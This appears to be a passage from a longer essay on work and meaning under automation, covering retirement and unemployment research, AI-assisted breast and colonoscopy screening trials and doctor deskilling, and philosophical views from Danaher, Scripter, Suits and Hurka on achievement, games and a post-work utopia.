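Retirees choose to stop paid work, and most do well. In large American surveys, more than 90 percent say they are satisfied with their lives. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 percent, dipped and then recovered for another 25 percent, and rose steadily for about 5 percent, often people who had left stressful or unpleasant jobs. He found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, although his data included only people who had lived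 for about eight years after retiring.

Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example by an employer, bad health or a sick relative. They are clearly worse off than people who retired by choice, even when researchers take account of health and income. The review gives no evidence that they are the same people as the quarter in Wang's study who had a dip.

Retirees also lose some things that life satisfaction does not measure. On average they report slightly less purpose, though people who leave hard jobs with little freedom often report more. Their memory gets worse too, and those who are very satisfied with retirement may not notice. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement ages and concluded that retiring early itself causes a significant drop in cognitive ability.

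### Gulf citizens in state jobs

The oil states of the Gulf come closer than anywhere else to Huxley's policy of keeping everyone in work whether or not the economy needs their labor. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. These jobs were secure and paid more than private ones for less work. Young citizens often preferred to stay unemployed until a public job opened up.

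Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied than private employees. This could be because their jobs are pleasant and well paid, and we can't tell from it how many of them do work that others rely on. But it suggests that easy, respected state jobs don't have to make people miserable the way the low-paid, low-status ones in Ilium do.

The evidence is stronger for the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American programme that resembled William James's army against nature and employed young men on environmental work during the Depression. Anna Aizer and her colleagues found that taking part added about a year to the men's lives and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent, although it made no difference to their wages at first. It also made them slightly taller, so the food may explain some of the gains. The results do not show whether the men felt the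 pride that James hoped for.

### Choice, substitutes and norms

Chan and colleagues identify three factors from these comparisons. The most obvious is whether people chose to leave work, which matters for mothers at home as well as for retirees. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, worse even than mothers who had to work for the money and would rather have been at home. This fits the desire account of wellbeing, but a choice to stay at home may reflect adaptive preferences, since a woman who has never been able to imagine having a job will still count as having chosen to stay at home.

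The review also uses "agency" to mean something longer-lasting, the power to leave an arrangement or bargain over it. Women who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for men, largely because many gave up paid work to raise children. Gulf citizens faced a similar problem on a larger scale when oil prices fell and governments cut subsidies. People protested, and the authorities often responded with more repression. People whose comfort depends entirely on somebody else's goodwill may score well for decades before anyone notices that dependence.

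The second factor is whether people have other activities that give them what a job would. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier, more satisfied and surer of their purpose. The benefits appear with as little as one hour a week, increase little beyond two hours, and are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. Cheerful people may be more likely to volunteer in the first place, a problem that also affects the Japanese survey of ikigai, but several of the volunteering studies followed the same people over time. Hobbies, especially physical ones, seem to help too, even though nobody else has to depend on them.

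People can be needed too much, as caring for grandchildren shows. Grandparents who babysit occasionally have better mental health on average, but those who raise their grandchildren are under more stress. Being able to return the children to their parents may matter nearly as much as being needed.

Social norms are the third factor. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and their status changed from unemployed to retired, even though they had no more money than before and spent their days in the same way. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age in their country.

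Neither Jahoda nor Fryer straightforwardly predicts this. The new pensioners gained no timetable, company or income, and status seems to be the only latent benefit that changed. Fryer could point out that a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit and that pensioners don't have to apply for jobs. But much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from being someone who ought to be working and isn't. Men usually suffer more from unemployment than women do, perhaps because other people expect them to have jobs and don't expect them to have much of a role at home.

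The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less distressed if their partner was also out of work, or if more people of their own sex in their region were. This is what we would expect if shame causes much of the harm, because unemployment should be less shameful when it is common.

### When nobody has to work

The finding about shame is the best reason to be hopeful about a society in which machines do all the jobs, because nobody there would be out of work while their neighbours went to work. Chan and colleagues think that norms about work could change radically if everyone were out of work, but they expect the old norms to persist if only some people lose their jobs.

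But nearly everyone in Marienthal was in the same position, and people there became apathetic anyway. Perhaps they were too poor for shared unemployment to help, or still thought of themselves as textile workers. If either explanation is right, a village that was richer or had been without work for two generations might do better. Job loss also raises mortality more in places with high unemployment, even though it causes less distress there, so shared unemployment may ease distress without preventing deaths.

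The people who did best without jobs benefited from living among others who worked. A retired engineer can feel that she has earned her rest because she spent forty years building bridges that people still use. In a world with no jobs, her granddaughter could not earn her rest that way. The lottery winners who kept working could do so because their employers needed them, and their colleagues would have minded if they had stopped coming. Gulf citizens could have light duties and good salaries because oil paid for them and foreign workers did most of the hard work.

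Volunteering would be affected too, although Chan and colleagues recommend it as a substitute for jobs. A man who drives patients to hospital is useful because they cannot get there by themselves. If cars drove themselves, and did it more safely, he would add nothing by driving, and the patients' thanks would start to sound like mere politeness. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls deep redundancy, where human effort serves no practical purpose, most of the volunteering in these studies would become as unnecessary as the jobs. We can't tell from the studies how much of its benefit would survive, because every volunteer in them was helping somebody who needed help, or at least believed they were.

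The figures on volunteering are encouraging in one respect. If an hour or two a week is enough, a society short of useful work might manage by sharing out a small amount, rather than finding forty hours a week for everyone. The volunteers were mostly retired people with a career behind them and plenty of other things to do, so a 25-year-old might well need more. But tasks that only a person can do may be the first to run out, and many more people could have a role if each did a few hours of them a week than if a few people did them full-time.

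## A hospital where the machine reads the scans

Safer self-driving cars would make volunteers who drive patients to hospital unnecessary, and better software may do the same to some of the doctors there. Radiologists spend years learning to spot a small tumour in a grey image. The work is difficult and patients' lives can depend on it, so few roles are more clearly meaningful. If software does it better, patients gain but radiologists have less meaningful work, so progress on a measured social good can conflict directly with a role.

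### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this routine or to screening with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that software gave each mammogram a risk score, which the team used to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it, and marked suspicious spots for them to check. A radiologist still read every image, but about 90 percent of those in the AI group went to only one, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

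Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round. The table combines their results with detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) includes in a review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*

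| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent, with AI support. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading.

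There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI support was not more than 20 percent worse on this measure. They narrowly succeeded, because their results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that doctors caught years early, which could save lives, and some might never have caused harm. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer, so we don't yet know how much the extra detection helps patients. Routine screening programmes have reported similar gains in detection. In Denmark, for example, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per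 1,000.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor draws a camera slowly back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is her adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI can now point out likely growths on the screen as she works. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. (Her own unit tried a system for three months, saw no improvement and did not keep it.)

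Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens to doctors who get used to this help and then have to work without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

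Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors may just have looked less carefully once they were used to the AI pointing out growths. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

The study was not randomised, so the seasons or the mix of patients could have affected the result. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to explain. But Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas the doctors found per examination also did not change.

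A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, so AI neither helped them nor left them worse. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and then to 36.3 percent without it, but the last figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

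In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent after the same kind of adjustment. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors make a fall of more than 24 percent unlikely. The two studies used different software and counted different things, and a doctor who has become careless might still notice the larger polyps. So it is too early to say that AI makes doctors worse at their jobs, though it might under some conditions.

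### What the doctor adds

Detection rates show how well doctors and software do together, but a doctor who wants to know whether she is still needed has to ask a different question. She needs to know her counterfactual contribution, the difference that her own effort makes. In cancer detection this is:

doctor's contribution = cancers the AI misses alone − cancers the AI and the doctor miss together

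The figures in this example are invented. Each row is about the same 100 cancers.

| Invented case | AI alone misses | AI and doctor miss | Doctor's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early AI | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| A better AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The better AI, with a doctor who overrides it | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The doctor saves one patient in 100 from a missed cancer when she works with the early AI, which gives her a good reason to come to work. With the better AI, she reads just as carefully but no longer changes any diagnoses. If she then starts to overrule it, she may catch one cancer it missed and dismiss two that it found. She will remember the cancer she caught, but may not learn of her two mistakes for a year or more.

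The calculation leaves out false alarms. A doctor who never finds an extra cancer but spares 50 healthy women a biopsy still contributes a great deal.

Real figures of this kind are scarce because most trials don't let the AI work alone. In MASAI, a radiologist saw every image, so the trial cannot show what the radiologists added. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that included AI alone. For every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, one radiologist with AI found 104 and the AI alone found 98. The radiologist therefore added about six, although the margins of error overlap and the true figure could be close to zero.

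Doctors were already in the bottom row in at least one experiment. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with the help of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, doctors without it scored 74, and GPT-4 on its own scored 92, so the doctors would have done better on this test by copying its answers. However, the trial used only six cases, and none involved a live patient who might have left out something important.

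Copying the AI has its own dangers, because a doctor adds something only when the AI is wrong and she is right, and bad advice does the most damage in those cases. In another study in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. The study used far more wrong suggestions than a real system would make, so these figures exaggerate the problem. Still, a doctor employed to catch the AI's mistakes may agree with many of them.

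### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm worry about what doctors in this position lose. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020), they argue that achievement is a key part of meaningful work and that automation reduces people's opportunities for it. They judge an achievement by the value of what the person produces, how she helped to cause it, how much effort or commitment she put into it, and whether she did it voluntarily. They think automation threatens all of these except the last.

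In the radiologist's case, the argument is strongest on cause and effort. If the software had already marked a tumour, she contributed less to finding it and needed less skill to see it. The argument is weaker on value, since an early diagnosis is worth as much to the patient whoever makes it.

Counterfactual contribution is a stricter test than theirs, and in one way it is too strict. If a surgeon performs a difficult operation that a colleague could have done equally well, her contribution is zero by this test, yet most of us would say that she achieved something. Although she is replaceable, she has a share in something people need, because the patient would die if there were no surgeons at all. With the better AI in the table, however, patients would do just as well if there were no radiologists.

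Lucas Scripter, a philosopher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thinks Danaher and Nyholm's argument is ambiguous. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates a weak version, that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement at work, from a strong one, that it will leave fewer overall. Scripter accepts the weak version, and calls it a genuine loss when AI replaces a doctor's hard-won skill at diagnosing skin cancer by eye. He thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not established the strong version, because AI could also create opportunities.

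AI could do this by spreading achievement more widely. If AI helps a country doctor in West Virginia diagnose cancers as well as a specialist in Boston, she will save patients she would once have lost. AI could also free people for other demanding tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over most of his profession's laborious calculations, and that economists now spend much more of their time designing models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

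Scripter considers the objection that these would be hollow achievements. If a device let anyone cure any disease by touch, its users would do enormous good, but it would be odd to congratulate them on their skill. He replies that real medicine is different because diagnosis is only a means to healing, and the treatment, surgery and explanation that follow remain hard.

That is a good reply as long as it is true. The country doctor's patients benefit from the AI's diagnosis, but somebody still has to act on it, so she deserves credit mainly for what she does after the diagnosis. The economists benefited because computers took over the calculations and left them the modelling. If software became better at modelling too, they would need to find other work. Scripter himself says that the strong version depends on facts that philosophers cannot supply.

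### People caught in the transition

People who lose old opportunities may not be able to use any new ones that appear. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) examines this problem in the period when many people have lost their jobs to AI but many others still have theirs. Scripter thinks people's projects grow out of their own history, so one cannot simply replace another. In his view, this is overlooked by those who say that people who lose their jobs can find meaning in family, sport, clubs or politics, perhaps more than they had at work. He calls rapid, large-scale losses of meaning "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes".

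A radiologist of 55 may have chosen her specialty at 28, moved cities for it, trained a dozen juniors and made most of her friends in the department. Joining a choir might be good for her, and she might come to love it, but it wouldn't build on those years. This is a real loss, though it doesn't mean her life must go badly from then on. Her situation could be harder than ordinary retirement, since she wouldn't have chosen to leave and colleagues in other departments would still be working.

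Scripter's argument does not apply to her granddaughter, who will never have trained as a radiologist. If the granddaughter's life lacks something, it is because too few roles are left for her, and retraining schemes for radiologists won't help with that.

### Patients and doctors

If the hospital keeps the doctor's role as it was, patients get worse care, but if it removes the role once the software can work without her, she loses meaningful work. Suppose a region screens 100,000 women and, to protect radiologists' work, has two of them read every image without AI. If MASAI's results hold there, screening will find about 140 fewer cancers than it would with AI.

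The conflict is mild at present because breast radiologists are in short supply in Sweden, and few are likely to regret losing 44 percent of their reading. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final MASAI results, says in AJMC, a medical news outlet, that she hopes AI will free them for other clinical tasks and shorten patients' waiting times. The dilemma becomes serious only if the doctor's contribution falls to zero. The hospital then can't avoid it by keeping her as a second reader, because her mistakes would start to cause deaths.

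Many people would say that patients come first, and this seems right. Hospitals exist to treat the sick, and a doctor who wanted her patients to have a worse test so that she could keep giving it would have misunderstood her job. She would also gain less than she hoped. Her role was worth having largely because it helped people, and it would now survive only because the hospital withheld something that helped them more. She would be like the men around the hole in the road in *Player Piano*, except that their work did little harm and hers would leave patients with a worse test.

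Hospitals let trainees operate under supervision, although a consultant would be quicker and probably safer, because future patients will need surgeons. The same reasoning could justify giving doctors regular practice without AI, in case a system breaks down or makes errors that nobody notices. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two thirds of cases. A doctor at the bedside sees one patient at a time and could hardly have noticed this. A few people checking the records of thousands of patients would have been more useful, so this kind of safeguard creates important roles, but not many.

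A hospital that puts patients first and installs the AI may still owe the doctor a pension, retraining or a say in how it uses the software.

### Care, explanation and responsibility

A more hopeful answer is that the role moves. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whom Scripter quotes in his 2024 paper, expects AI to take over diagnosis and leave doctors and nurses to console patients and make them feel cared for. This would be a meaningful role by any standard. A frightened woman who has just heard that she has cancer needs somebody to sit with her and explain what happens next, and she may want that to be a person however good the software is. (Relationships in which only one particular person will do raise further questions, which matter more when machines can do everything else.)

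But screening offers little of this work. About 98 percent of the women in MASAI were not called back, and the radiologist never met most of them. Lund University notes that a woman in the AI group would have noticed no difference. Caring for the other 2 percent is important, but it won't occupy everyone who used to read the images. Some radiologists also chose the field because they liked studying images in a quiet room. They were good at that, but they may be poor at comforting strangers, which a good nurse could do better.

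The doctor could instead take responsibility for the result. Patients may reasonably want a named person who answers for their diagnosis. Taking responsibility is worth something if she can understand and change the decision, but otherwise she is there mainly to take the blame. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable whether she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a correct one. If she always follows the AI to be safe, she becomes one of the order-followers Danaher and Nyholm describe, and Scripter would say she has lost autonomy rather than achievement.

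### A fair chance to contribute

The doctor might accept that patients come first and still feel that somebody owes her something. Caleb Althorpe, who holds that meaningful work must contribute to society, and the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns have asked what justice would require if machines did most work. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, they count as work anything that meets other people's needs, whether or not it is paid. So in the future they imagine, most people no longer do anything useful or necessary to others, at home or in a job.

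They list five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaningfulness and social contribution. They argue that people could get the first four elsewhere. For instance, a basic income could replace wages, and an athlete could still develop her talent even if people watched robots play instead. Whether games can fill this gap is a large, separate question. Social contribution is different because they define work as doing something useful for others.

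This looks like a strong reason to protect work, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that contribution may no longer matter to justice in such a world. They would be right if contribution matters only because people have needs, since somebody else would have met them. Their suggestion is less convincing if contributing is also good for the contributor, as it might have been for Wanda Hagstrohm, who took no comfort in having clean laundry.

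They expect one kind of work to remain, the emotional side of caring for people, and they argue that fairness requires everyone to do an equal share of it. They see this care as a burden that now falls more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Lee offers the same work to displaced doctors as a consolation. It can be either, depending on how much of it a person has to do and whether she is good at it. Grandparents, for example, enjoy babysitting more than bringing up the children. Sharing the work could therefore be fair both because it would relieve people who have too much of it and because it would give some to people who have none.

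The American philosopher John Rawls gives another reason to care about the doctor. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, meaning something people need whatever else they want from life. To have self-respect, people need to feel that their plans are worth carrying out and that they can carry them out. A just society can provide the conditions for self-respect, though it can't hand it out directly.

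Rawls did not think these conditions had to include a job. In the same book he says it is normally enough to belong to some group whose members value what one does, and a chess club could be such a group. He seemed to ask for more in an introduction to the 1996 edition of *Political Liberalism*, where he wrote that people without the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect and feel caught in their society rather than members of it. He wanted the government to act as employer of last resort. The two views are compatible if people need work for self-respect mainly in societies like ours, where they respect one another for working. That would fit the finding that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives as soon as they counted as retired.

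None of this gives the radiologist a right to her old job. Rawls wanted fair competition for positions, and she hasn't been treated unfairly just because something else reads scans better. At most, her society owes her a fair chance to contribute in some other way. Patients don't owe her that chance, so it doesn't justify giving them a worse test. A government can provide it while there is still useful work to share, as Lower Austria did in Marienthal. If no one's help made a difference any longer, the government could only invent tasks, which wouldn't give her a chance to contribute.

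### What curing cancer would not fix

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who trained in biology, extends the argument from one hospital to society as a whole. In *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) notes that technology leaders who disagree about almost everything else now defend AI by saying that it may cure cancer. She considers curing disease a noble aim but thinks these leaders misunderstand what people fear, which is losing control over their lives and having no purpose. Better health does not address those fears. She thinks the promise is attractive because modern societies are good at talking about health and comfort but have become bad at talking about dignity.

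Teslo concludes from polls that people are attached to the role as well as the income, and her evidence is suggestive. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 percent were worried that people would lose their jobs to AI, and this was the most common fear in every state. In other polls, most people wanted the government to respond by creating good-paying jobs rather than by giving people money. But the jobs in those polls paid well, and people may doubt that a government would keep sending the cheques. The refugees in Bangladesh who kept working without pay are better evidence for her view.

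Teslo goes further and says that curing disease would not be worth it if it meant a permanent loss of standing for most people. She does not claim that we face this choice. If we did, people's answers would probably depend on their circumstances. A man waiting for a biopsy result might find her view too lofty, though he could well have agreed with it a month earlier.

Teslo's scenario also differs from the hospital in how many people lose a role. In the hospital, a few dozen radiologists lose one and many thousands of women get a better test, so it is fairly easy to decide for the patients. Teslo imagines a loss that falls on nearly everyone, including the patients. A woman whose cancer the AI finds at 50 would almost certainly still want it found, even though she might live another 35 years in a society where nobody needs her to do anything.

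## A utopia in which people play games

A woman with 35 healthy years ahead of her and nothing useful to do could take up golf. Bernard Suits, who taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Canada, took this kind of answer seriously. In *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), he argued that if machines met every practical need, playing games would be the main thing left worth doing, though he suspected that most people would refuse to live that way.

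The book is a comic dialogue. In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings all summer and goes hungry in winter, and the ants lecture him on prudence. Suits's Grasshopper would rather starve than work, and he explains why to two disciples, Skepticus and Prudence. *Grasshoppers in the House* (Sailors 2023), a review of the book's posthumous sequel, describes the original as now canonical in the philosophy of sport.

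### Goal, means, rules and attitude

Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as an example of a word that nobody can define. He thought that chess, football and patience share only overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. Suits disagreed and proposed a definition with four parts. The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019) explains this definition using golf in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*

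The goal in golf is to get a ball into a hole in the ground. Anyone could describe or achieve this without knowing that golf exists. The means are whatever the rules allow, such as hitting the ball with clubs. The rules forbid more efficient means, so a golfer may not walk down the fairway and drop the ball in by hand. The attitude is that players willingly accept these rules because there would be no golf without them. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

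This definition covers mountaineering, which few people call a game, and leaves out ring-a-ring o' roses, which the Grasshopper considers a kind of dance. Hurka doesn't mind the poor fit with ordinary English, because golf, chess and climbing share these features.

### Building houses for fun

Suits's utopia goes further than Vonnegut's Ilium. *Homo Ludens*, Kontos's (1981) review of Suits's book, describes machines that respond to people's thoughts, so nobody even has to press a button. Everyone can have yachts and diamonds, and people no longer have economic or psychological problems. Skepticus objects that this seems to leave no work, government, art, morality, science, love or friendship.

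The Grasshopper replies that people need some effort to make their lives worth living. Effort requires an obstacle, and his utopia has no necessary ones. People there can therefore make an effort only by choosing to take on unnecessary obstacles, which is what he means by playing a game.

Skepticus points out that scientists enjoy the search as well as the answer, and that Alexander the Great despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. The Grasshopper accepts this and lets his utopians do any of the old jobs they want. He imagines a man who, bored after ten years of travelling and lying in the sun, decides to build houses. Nobody needs them, because the machines supply houses at once, so he is like a golfer who could have put the ball in the hole by hand. A second man takes up science although the computers already hold every answer, like someone who does today's crossword without waiting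 for tomorrow's solution.

The Grasshopper thinks people would do more than play games, because games would make other parts of life possible. Once people are striving again, they can admire one another, make friends over a shared effort, and feel the joy of winning and the bitterness of losing, which gives artists something to work with.

He even suggests that Alexander could have given the world back and started again, as chess players reset the board. Kontos calls this absurd because a second conquest would be an anticlimax. This is a good objection where being first matters. A student who works out natural selection for herself may be delighted, but unlike Darwin, she isn't telling everyone something new. The objection is weaker for carpentry, since a carpenter can enjoy her tenth house as much as her first.

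Kontos also complains that these utopians still have the desires of the old world. People who grew up in utopia might neither want yachts nor get bored as the Grasshopper expects. They might be happy with friends, music and Wordsworth, none of which requires overcoming an obstacle.

### The Grasshopper's last vision

Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Skepticus says that this utopia would suit people who are very keen on games, but most people want their activities to have a purpose. His remark gives the Grasshopper a vision of how the utopia would collapse. Mitchell quotes the vision at length in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*.

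In the vision, people decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are merely games. They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and eventually they ban the computers. After a while, everyone comes to believe again that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games go back to being a way to fill spare time.

Readers disagree about what Suits meant by this. Mitchell lists critics who treat the utopia as a guiding ideal, and one who dismisses it as "postmodern babble". An article in Research Outreach describes the utopians as choosing between oblivion and delusion, because they must either face the emptiness of their games or deceive themselves about it.

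But once the law has banned the computers, people really do need carpenters, so a carpenter who believes that others rely on him is no longer deluded. The utopians have made the belief true by giving up something better, much as the rebels in *Player Piano* tried to do. Houses built without computers might have a few leaks, but people would die if doctors had to work without them too.

### Hurka on difficulty

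In his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), Hurka argues that playing games is good in itself, though he disagrees with Suits that it is the highest good. People generally count achievement as part of a good life. Building up a successful business is normally an achievement and tying a shoelace is not, largely because building a business is harder. If difficulty makes an activity better, it can do so even when the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole.

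He illustrates this with a model in which each goal a person reaches by skill rather than luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a chess player wins by trapping a bishop and then promoting a pawn, and each of these steps required her to reach two smaller goals first.

| Goals reached | Number | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller goals | 4 | 1 | 4 |
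| Trapping the bishop, promoting the pawn | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Winning the game | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 7 | | 17 |

Seven unconnected successes would be worth only seven units. Nobody could measure real lives like this, and Hurka calls the model artificial, but it shows how an activity can gain value from its structure alone. By this reasoning, chess is worth a good deal and rock, paper, scissors almost nothing. Hurka also argues that people who play a game for its own sake love it for its difficulty, and that loving something good for what makes it good is itself good.

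A sceptic could say that the model is too generous, because someone who spent five years building a working clock out of dried pasta would score very well. Hurka can reply that the clockmaker has achieved something, though less than a person whose work was just as difficult and also useful.

Hurka says that success in a game is a lesser good. He thinks we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, because Mandela's work was also hard and helped to free a country. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the procedures of farming or medicine, but they could not have the good of feeding or curing anyone. Hurka thinks such a world might still be better overall than ours.

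### Chess after computers

Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and an ordinary phone can now do it, but millions of people still play. Suits's definition helps to explain why. The rules already forbid many easier ways of getting a king into checkmate, such as making three moves in a row, and asking a computer is another. A player who does it has cheated, and a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit has not climbed the mountain. Radiologists cannot protect their work with a rule against using computers, because their patients want the tumour found by whatever means works best.

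Some players have still lost something because of computers. A grandmaster who thought of a new opening move in 1960 added to what people knew about chess, but today, like Suits's scientist, she may well be finding something a computer could have shown her. Lee Se-dol retired from Go three years after his defeat and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. His excellence had depended partly on being the best, so most players did not share his loss.

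The popularity of chess also doesn't show that games alone could give people enough meaning. Nearly everyone who plays has a job, a family, studies or a pension earned through work, and many play to rest from their other obligations. Even professionals who play all day have the job of entertaining an audience.

Some philosophers think Hurka overrates achievement. John Tasioulas, in the other half of *Games and the Good*, argues that the main good in games is play. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, thinks people can value the struggle for many reasons, including its beauty and what it teaches them. He also objects that difficulty is a commonplace value, which people can find in more important activities such as winning a just war. Hurka (2022) finds this objection puzzling, and it does seem beside the point, since games can be good for a reason that also applies to other things. In a utopia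 without work, it would help if Tasioulas and Nguyen were also right, because a golfer who never improves could still get a great deal out of golf.

### Danaher's case against work

Suits wrote his book mainly in praise of games. John Danaher, who described the achievement gap with Sven Nyholm, also criticizes the work that games would replace. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work makes most people miserable and that we should hasten its end.

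He defines work as what people do for pay or in the hope of it, so raising one's own children does not count. He accepts that some people love their jobs, but he argues, as he also does in a chapter of the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, that work is structurally bad and that technology is making it worse. A structural fault is one that a worker cannot escape by trying harder or changing jobs.

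An employee spends much of her waking life under a boss who can tell her when to eat, what to wear and sometimes what she may say in public, and who can take away her income. If she leaves, her next employer will have much the same powers. Many companies have replaced steady jobs with short contracts or app-based work, so people do not know what they will earn next month. Software lets managers watch workers more closely than any foreman could. A few people at the top take a large share of the rewards.

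Work also takes up far more time than the contracted hours, because people have to commute, recover from work and prepare for it, often starting in childhood. They cannot easily cut back alone. A lawyer who goes home at five loses the promotion to one who stays until nine, even though both might have preferred to leave at five.

Many jobs don't provide the things that defenders of work praise. The New Rambler's *The Shame of Work* quotes David Frayne, who describes work for many people as "a struggle against boredom, meaninglessness and exhaustion". Many people in Britain think their jobs contribute nothing, and they would probably agree with him.

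Danaher has a good answer available to the seemingly strong objection that unemployed people are unhappy. Our societies make people depend on jobs for income and respect, and then look down on anyone without one. The unhappiness of unemployed people therefore doesn't show that work is good for them, just as harm to a shopkeeper who stops paying protection money doesn't show that the gang was good for him. The unemployed Germans who felt better once they counted as retired are good evidence for this answer.

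Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie University, accepts that much is wrong with modern work, but argues in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away* that we still need it, partly because it binds communities together. Governments and unions could also improve many of the conditions Danaher complains about, with shorter hours, secure contracts and a say for workers. Danaher can reply that people have long tried to do this, and that employers who treat workers better may lose business to those who don't.

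The refugee camp experiment is harder for him to explain. Most people in the camp had no jobs, so unemployment is unlikely to have marked anyone as a failure, yet working helped people more than receiving the same amount of money without work. But the work was part-time and short-term, so the result may not apply to a career of fifty-hour weeks.

### Becoming useful again, or giving it up

Danaher sees two ways for people to live well if machines do nearly everything better than they do. In the first, the cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to keep up with the machines and remain useful. The Dublin Review of Books mentions attractions such as exploring space and doing new kinds of science and art. Danaher decides against the cyborg utopia because people would depend too much on the technology and would have to keep working.

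Danaher had been more hopeful about combining people with technology two years earlier. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he warned that automation could undermine meaning if it spread beyond the economy, but thought an "integrative approach" to technology might contain the danger.

Danaher's preferred choice in 2019 is a virtual utopia. He calls a life virtual if people spend it on activities they know to be fairly trivial, which do not keep anyone alive or add much to the world's knowledge, goodness or beauty. Computers are optional, so a chess club would qualify, as would a computer-generated fantasy world. People could plan, make decisions, get better at difficult things, and show courage, generosity and fair play. Danaher admits they would have to accept that their activities are disconnected from how well the world goes.

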